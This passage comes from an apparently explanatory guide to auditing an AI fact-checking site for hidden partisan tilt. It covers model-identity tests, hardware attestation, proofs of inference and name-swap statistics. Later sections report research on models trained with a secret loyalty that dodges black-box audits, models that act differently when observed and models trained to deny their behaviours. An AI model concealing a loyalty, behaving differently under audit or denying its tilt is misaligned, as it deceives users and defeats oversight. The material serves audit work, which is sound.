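| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% |

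The last two rows show the same model, so its settings can matter as much as its identity. Even when the developer's version answered a quarter of the requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time. Across 26 honest services running Qwen or Google's Gemma, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Each audit took a few minutes of computing and cost less than $0.16 in fees, so the method is already practical for open models.

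The campaign site would pose a problem because it adds its own system prompt. One service did this openly, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. If the site published its prompt, the auditor could add it to the legitimate configurations and rerun the test. A site that still failed would probably be using a different prompt or model.

The test might also detect a version of the model that someone had tuned to favour Adams, even if the prompts weren't about politics. Gao and colleagues tuned a small Llama model on computer code, and their test detected the change more than half the time from how the model continued Wikipedia articles. But an operator who knows about the tests can try to imitate the expected model's style, and Mei and colleagues cite research showing that such spoofing works against some identity tests.

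A cooperative operator can make the check much stricter. A model uses random numbers to choose its words, and *DiFR* (2025) describes having the service and the auditor use the same numbers. The auditor can then rerun a prompt and should get almost exactly the same answer, which makes a substituted model much easier to detect.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors can isolate a program so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it while it runs. When the program starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. A voter's browser could check that the fingerprint matches the one the auditor recorded.

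The fingerprint must cover everything that affects the evaluator's judgments. If the site loads its prompt from a database after start-up, the operator could change the prompt without changing the fingerprint.

Attestation is already practical. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that it slowed well-configured language models by about 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 chips, though models running on standard software could lose 30–40% of their speed. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but not security. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a 4–8% loss on the older H100.

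The main weakness of attestation is physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, that require someone to attach a device to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the trend has been to accept less protection against such attacks in return for speed. An attestation from a computer in Adams's campaign office is therefore weaker evidence than one from a cloud company's guarded data centre.

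A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the operator supplies a proof that the committed model produced that output from that input. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so the proof system turns its computation into claims about very large sums. It then tests these claims with a series of random challenges that a false claim would almost certainly fail.

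Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that needs about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The fastest system it lists, from the company Attestable, handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which is fast enough for conversation. Most of the others are still research prototypes.

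*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster alternative to a full proof. The operator commits to all the values inside the network and then reveals those along one path through it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 388 seconds. However, revealing a single path leaves most of the calculation unchecked.

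These proofs can also keep chosen inputs secret. In principle, the campaign site could hide its prompt but prove that it uses the same one for auditors and voters. The auditor could then be confident that a swap test measured the system voters use. But a proof covers only the calculation it specifies. If the proof leaves out a filter that runs afterwards, the operator could still suppress verdicts that hurt Adams. The proof also doesn't make the web pages that the model retrieves more reliable.

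### Who rates the sources?

Reliability labels beside a chatbot's links, such as those from NewsGuard's browser extension, can help with that last problem. A label might have warned voters that the Kalamazoo Beacon wasn't an ordinary local newspaper. But a label is another evaluator's verdict, and the company issuing it may be biased or have a commercial interest. C2PA's system raises a similar question, since someone has to decide which signers belong on its trusted list.

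Accurate labels can also falsely reassure readers, because a set of credible sources may still lean one way, as in the Stanford fact-checking study. A reader who saw only good ratings would have no reason to suspect the lean.

An auditor can test a rating company much as it would test the campaign site. It could pick left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records on accuracy, corrections and ownership disclosure, and check whether they get similar scores. Agreement between rating companies with different funders and politics would be further evidence that the ratings are impartial, unless the companies copy each other or use the same data.

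Readers would depend less on the rater if labels gave checkable facts. "This site doesn't name its owner, and all 16 of its stories are about one candidate" is more useful than a score of 40 out of 100, because anyone can open the site and verify both claims.

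## How should a test for impartiality be designed and read?

A swap test checks whether the campaign site treats Adams and Baker alike by submitting the same claim under each candidate's name and comparing the verdicts. Records of who owns and runs the site can't show this. The auditor also doesn't need to find out which claims are false, which is the hardest part of measuring error rates. If the site rates the claim that crime fell as true when it comes from Adams and false when it comes from Baker, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

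### Building the test

An auditor could proceed like this:

1. Write 400 claims that either candidate could have made, such as "violent crime in the county fell by 8% last year". Cover 20 topics, with 20 claims on each.
2. Make two versions of each claim that are identical except for the candidate's name.
3. Submit the versions in random order, each in a new conversation, so that one can't affect the other. Submit each version three times and keep the majority verdict, because answers vary by chance.
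4. Have a program read the "true" and "false" verdicts. If people or AI judges also grade the explanations, replace both names with "the candidate" first.
5. Before starting, publish the number of pairs, the measure of tilt and the rule for counting refusals. Keep the claims themselves secret, so that the operator can't prepare for them.

Publishing the plan matters because different measures can give different results. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, tested five models for nationality bias using three common methods. Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on one and second on another. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could pick the one that supported the conclusion they wanted.

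Fair pairs of questions are hard to write. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) designed a test of how models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. They haven't yet run it on any model, but the first reviewer of 25 groups of draft questions found faults in 24. Three drafts revealed the test's purpose by asking for things like "the same depth and style" for both communities. They plan to accept a finding only if it appears in two complete runs, and to report how often a model answers at all, since a model that refused everyone would otherwise look perfectly fair.

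A swap can also show what causes a tilt. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) kept the evidence for each claim the same but swapped the labels that marked its sources as high or low trust. This changed 4–23% of confident verdicts in Qwen3 models and up to 50% in a model trained for fact-checking. Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", which is defensible when a source looks unreliable. But some verdicts switched between "supports" and "refutes", although the evidence had not changed. If the campaign site labels its sources, its operator could help Adams just by marking the outlets that support Baker as unreliable, so the auditor should swap those labels as well.

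### Claims that don't survive the swap

Swapping the speaker's name can change whether a claim is true. "I voted against the tariff bill" may be true of Baker and false of Adams, so different verdicts would be correct. Sometimes the auditor can replace such a claim with one whose truth doesn't depend on the speaker, such as "the tariff bill raised steel prices." Otherwise, the auditor can pair two different claims, such as one about each candidate's vote on a bill, both documented in the official record, and compare the evaluator's error rates for the two candidates. This gives weaker evidence than swapping names on the same claim, because someone has to judge that the paired claims are equally easy to check.

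Counting verdicts on whatever the candidates happened to say would be worse, because a difference in verdicts could come from a difference in what they said. The Oxford Internet Institute's *social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* describes research suggesting that platforms may suspend more conservatives simply because conservatives share more misinformation.

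Changing a name in a test can change more than which side the model is judging, even when the stated facts stay the same. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) found that telling people a country is a democracy also changes their beliefs about where it is. A model may similarly assume that Adams's crime figure comes from a different source than Baker's. The paper recommends checking for this with placebo tests, which ask about background facts that the change shouldn't affect. The auditor could ask the site's model who collected the figures, using each name in turn.

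They also tested some remedies on people. Asking participants to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Specifying background details helped only with those details and closely related ones. Building a chance event into the scenario tended to help with all the background details, though it raised other problems. For the campaign site, the prompt might say that the candidates tossed a coin to decide who would announce the county's crime figures.

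Some claims also sound odd coming from one side. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements while varying the stated author. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its stated reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) suggests that the model was reacting to a mismatch between speaker and opinion, which isn't the same as disliking Chinese people. An auditor can allow for this by including equal numbers of claims that sound typical of Adams and of Baker. A general tilt towards Adams should show up in both groups.

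Suppose Adams does have a record of false statements. Whether the test should remove its effect depends on what the auditor wants to know. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters and found that they preferred Hispanic candidates when the traits associated with ethnicity varied along with it, but not when everything else was equal. Both results are valid, but they answer different questions. When a fact-checker has good evidence, the speaker's record shouldn't matter, so the auditor should hold everything else equal. When the evidence is thin, some extra doubt about an unreliable speaker is reasonable.

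### Reading the result

Suppose the 400 pairs come out like this:

| | "True" under Baker's name | "False" under Baker's name |
|---|---|---|
| "True" under Adams's name | 180 | 40 |
| "False" under Adams's name | 20 | 160 |

The name made no difference in 340 pairs. Of the other 60, 40 favoured Adams and 20 favoured Baker. If the site were impartial, we'd expect those 60 to split roughly evenly. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far they depart from an even split:

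(40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so this is good evidence of a tilt. The tilt is 20 out of 400, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 points.

Pairing the ratings makes the tilt easier to detect. The site rated 220 claims true under Adams's name and 200 under Baker's. If the auditor compared those totals as though they came from two unrelated sets of claims, p would be about 0.16 and the tilt would look like noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for this reason and also warns about similar questions. If the auditor had written only 40 claims and reworded each one ten times, the 400 pairs would contain much less information. In one of Miller's real examples, accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. Doubling it here would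 make the 5-point tilt statistically insignificant.

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove the site is fair. If the 60 pairs had split 33 to 27, p would be about 0.44, but the tilt could plausibly be anything from 2 points in Baker's favour to 5 in Adams's. To show that a tilt is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the tilt is within a chosen margin. By the formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), if a fair site's verdicts differ in 15% of pairs, the auditor would need about 2,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that its tilt is under 2 points.

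### How a narrow tilt hides in an average

Now suppose the site is fair on 19 of the 20 topics but favours Adams by 20 points on tariffs. Its average tilt is only 1 point. The number of pairs needed to detect a tilt is approximately:

pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / tilt)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a tilt of that size. The standard deviation measures how much the result varies from pair to pair. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that it depends on how often the two versions disagree. If they disagree in a quarter of pairs, the standard deviation is about 0.5.

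| What the auditor tests | Tilt | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All topics together | 1 point | (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.01)² = 19,600 |
| Tariffs only | 20 points | (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.20)² = 49 |

An auditor who suspects tariffs therefore needs about 50 pairs, and one who tests everything together needs 400 times as many.

If the auditor doesn't suspect a particular topic, they can test each one separately. But 20 tests at the 5% level would give a perfectly fair site a 64% chance of failing at least one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. With 20 topics, the strongest result would need a p-value below 0.0025. That takes about 94 pairs per topic, or roughly 1,900 in total, so the 400-pair test would be too small. But 1,900 pairs is still a tenth of the number needed to test the overall average.

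Averages can also hide opposing tilts. A site that favours Adams by 20 points on tariffs and Baker by 20 points on schools would have an average tilt of zero.

The choice of topics can change how large an effect a test finds. In Germani and Spitale's study, attributing statements to a person from China, rather than giving no author, lowered the DeepSeek model's agreement by 6.2% across all topics but by 24.4% on politics and international relations.

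### How many flagged evaluators are disguised advocates?

Suppose 2% of evaluators are disguised advocates, and a test catches half of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 evaluators, the test flags 10 of the 20 disguised advocates and 49 of the other 980. Only 10 of the 59 flagged evaluators, or 17%, are disguised advocates.

Running the same test again would clear evaluators that failed by bad luck. But some of the 49 may have real tilts that nobody intended, and these evaluators would fail every time. If accidental tilts are common, the test will flag many more than 5% of the evaluators that aren't disguised advocates, and the share of flagged evaluators that are disguised advocates will fall below 17%.

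### When does a panel of judges help?

An auditor can compare the campaign site's one-word verdicts without a judge, but needs one to compare its explanations. The auditor might use a panel of AI judges from different developers. This works well against faults that the judges don't share. For example, if one judge prefers text from its own developer's model, the others can outvote it. But the panel will still have any fault that most of its judges share.

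Researchers measure this with the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err on the same items. It gives a rough number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in each pair relate. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels at choosing the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops.

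| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Model and prompt combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

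Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. The three leading models from rival companies shared more of their errors than three models from Google did. Adding small open models made the panel more independent but not reliably more accurate. On one set of questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three rivals. On another, it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0%.

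Results are also mixed on whether panels outperform single judges. In *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual judge, but in Kohli's experiments the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

None of these studies measured political favouritism, but a shared political lean would cause the same problem. Hossain and colleagues recommend first trying the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers. For this test, people from both campaigns could agree on the examples.

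The auditor should also count each pair once, however many judges vote on it, because nine judges' votes on 400 pairs aren't 3,600 independent observations. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting every vote separately produced a significant difference in 28% of samples where counting each item once did not.

### From tilt to intent

A tilt that benefits only one person is harder to explain as an accident. If the site's model picked up a general political lean in training, it should also favour other candidates who share Adams's party and positions. The auditor can check this by repeating the swap test with those candidates.

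Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, did something similar with a model they had trained to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician. When they put that politician's name in their questions, the loyalty appeared 18% of the time, compared with 4–8% for four other names. The auditor needs a name to try, however. A bias toward several politicians could also still be intentional, because a model trained without counterexamples sometimes served similar politicians too.

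Suppose 60% of the disguised advocates among the 59 flagged evaluators favour one specific candidate, but only 10% of the others do (these rates are invented). Then 6 disguised advocates and about 5 others show this preference, so seeing it in a flagged evaluator raises the probability that the evaluator is a disguised advocate from 17% to 55%.

A tilt that disappears under observation is also suspicious. The auditor could check for this by running the same 400 pairs from ordinary accounts and from one that openly belongs to an auditor. A significant 5-point tilt in the first run and none in the second wouldn't be enough to show a change, because the difference between the runs has its own margin of error. The p-value for that difference would be about 0.07, so the auditor would need more pairs. Even a real change could be innocent, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently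 without anyone having planned it. Code that sends known auditors to a different prompt would be much stronger evidence of intent.

A denial matters more when it comes from a person than from a model. A model may sincerely deny a tilt because it doesn't know how its developer trained it, and the AuditBench models denied their behaviours because researchers had trained them to. If the operator says the system prompt never mentions the candidates, but the logged prompt tells the model to go easy on Adams, the denial is false, though it is a lie only if the person who made it knew about the instruction.

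Internal documents are usually the best evidence because they can state the purpose outright. An order for training examples that favour Adams, or a payment from Adams's campaign for "friendlier ratings", would be hard to explain as innocent. The investigator still has to confirm that the document is genuine and find out who approved it. One employee's message may show only what that employee wanted, which is how xAI explained the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt.

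### What a user can do in ten minutes, and what needs an auditor

A voter who is suspicious of the site can make a quick check:

1. Pick five claims that either candidate could have made. Ask about each one under both names, using a new conversation every time and turning memory off if possible.
2. Open two of the links and see whether they support the verdicts.
3. Find out who owns the site, and look for a recent verdict that hurt the candidate it seems to favour.
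4. Save dated copies of anything odd.

Five pairs can expose a fake source or a very large tilt, but they can't establish a small one. If all five produced different verdicts, a fair site would still favour the same side every time in 1 test out of 16. It takes six disagreements in the same direction to reach the usual 5% significance level. If verdicts differ in only 15% of pairs, the voter would need about 40 pairs to get six disagreements in either direction. One or two odd verdicts are a good reason to try more claims or contact a journalist, but not to accuse the site of working for Adams.

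An AI model that rates claims can run a similar check on itself by judging the claim without a name, then under each name in separate conversations, and telling the user if the verdict changes. Reminding the model to be fair doesn't replace this check. When Su and colleagues told models that source labels shouldn't affect the verdict, verdicts changed more often in 14 of 15 comparisons, though the same prompt also advised caution when the only evidence came from low-trust sources. A model assessing another evaluator should ask for paired verdicts, report the size and uncertainty of any tilt, and say that verdicts alone seldom reveal intent.

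Running a test with 1,900 pairs requires an auditor, as does repeating it across accounts with different histories. An auditor normally needs the operator's cooperation to read the prompts and logs, compare the model with its original version, or confirm that the system being tested is the one voters use. Private messages and payment records are harder to get and may require a whistleblower or a court order. Without them, an auditor may be able to prove that the site favours Adams, but not that anyone intended it to.
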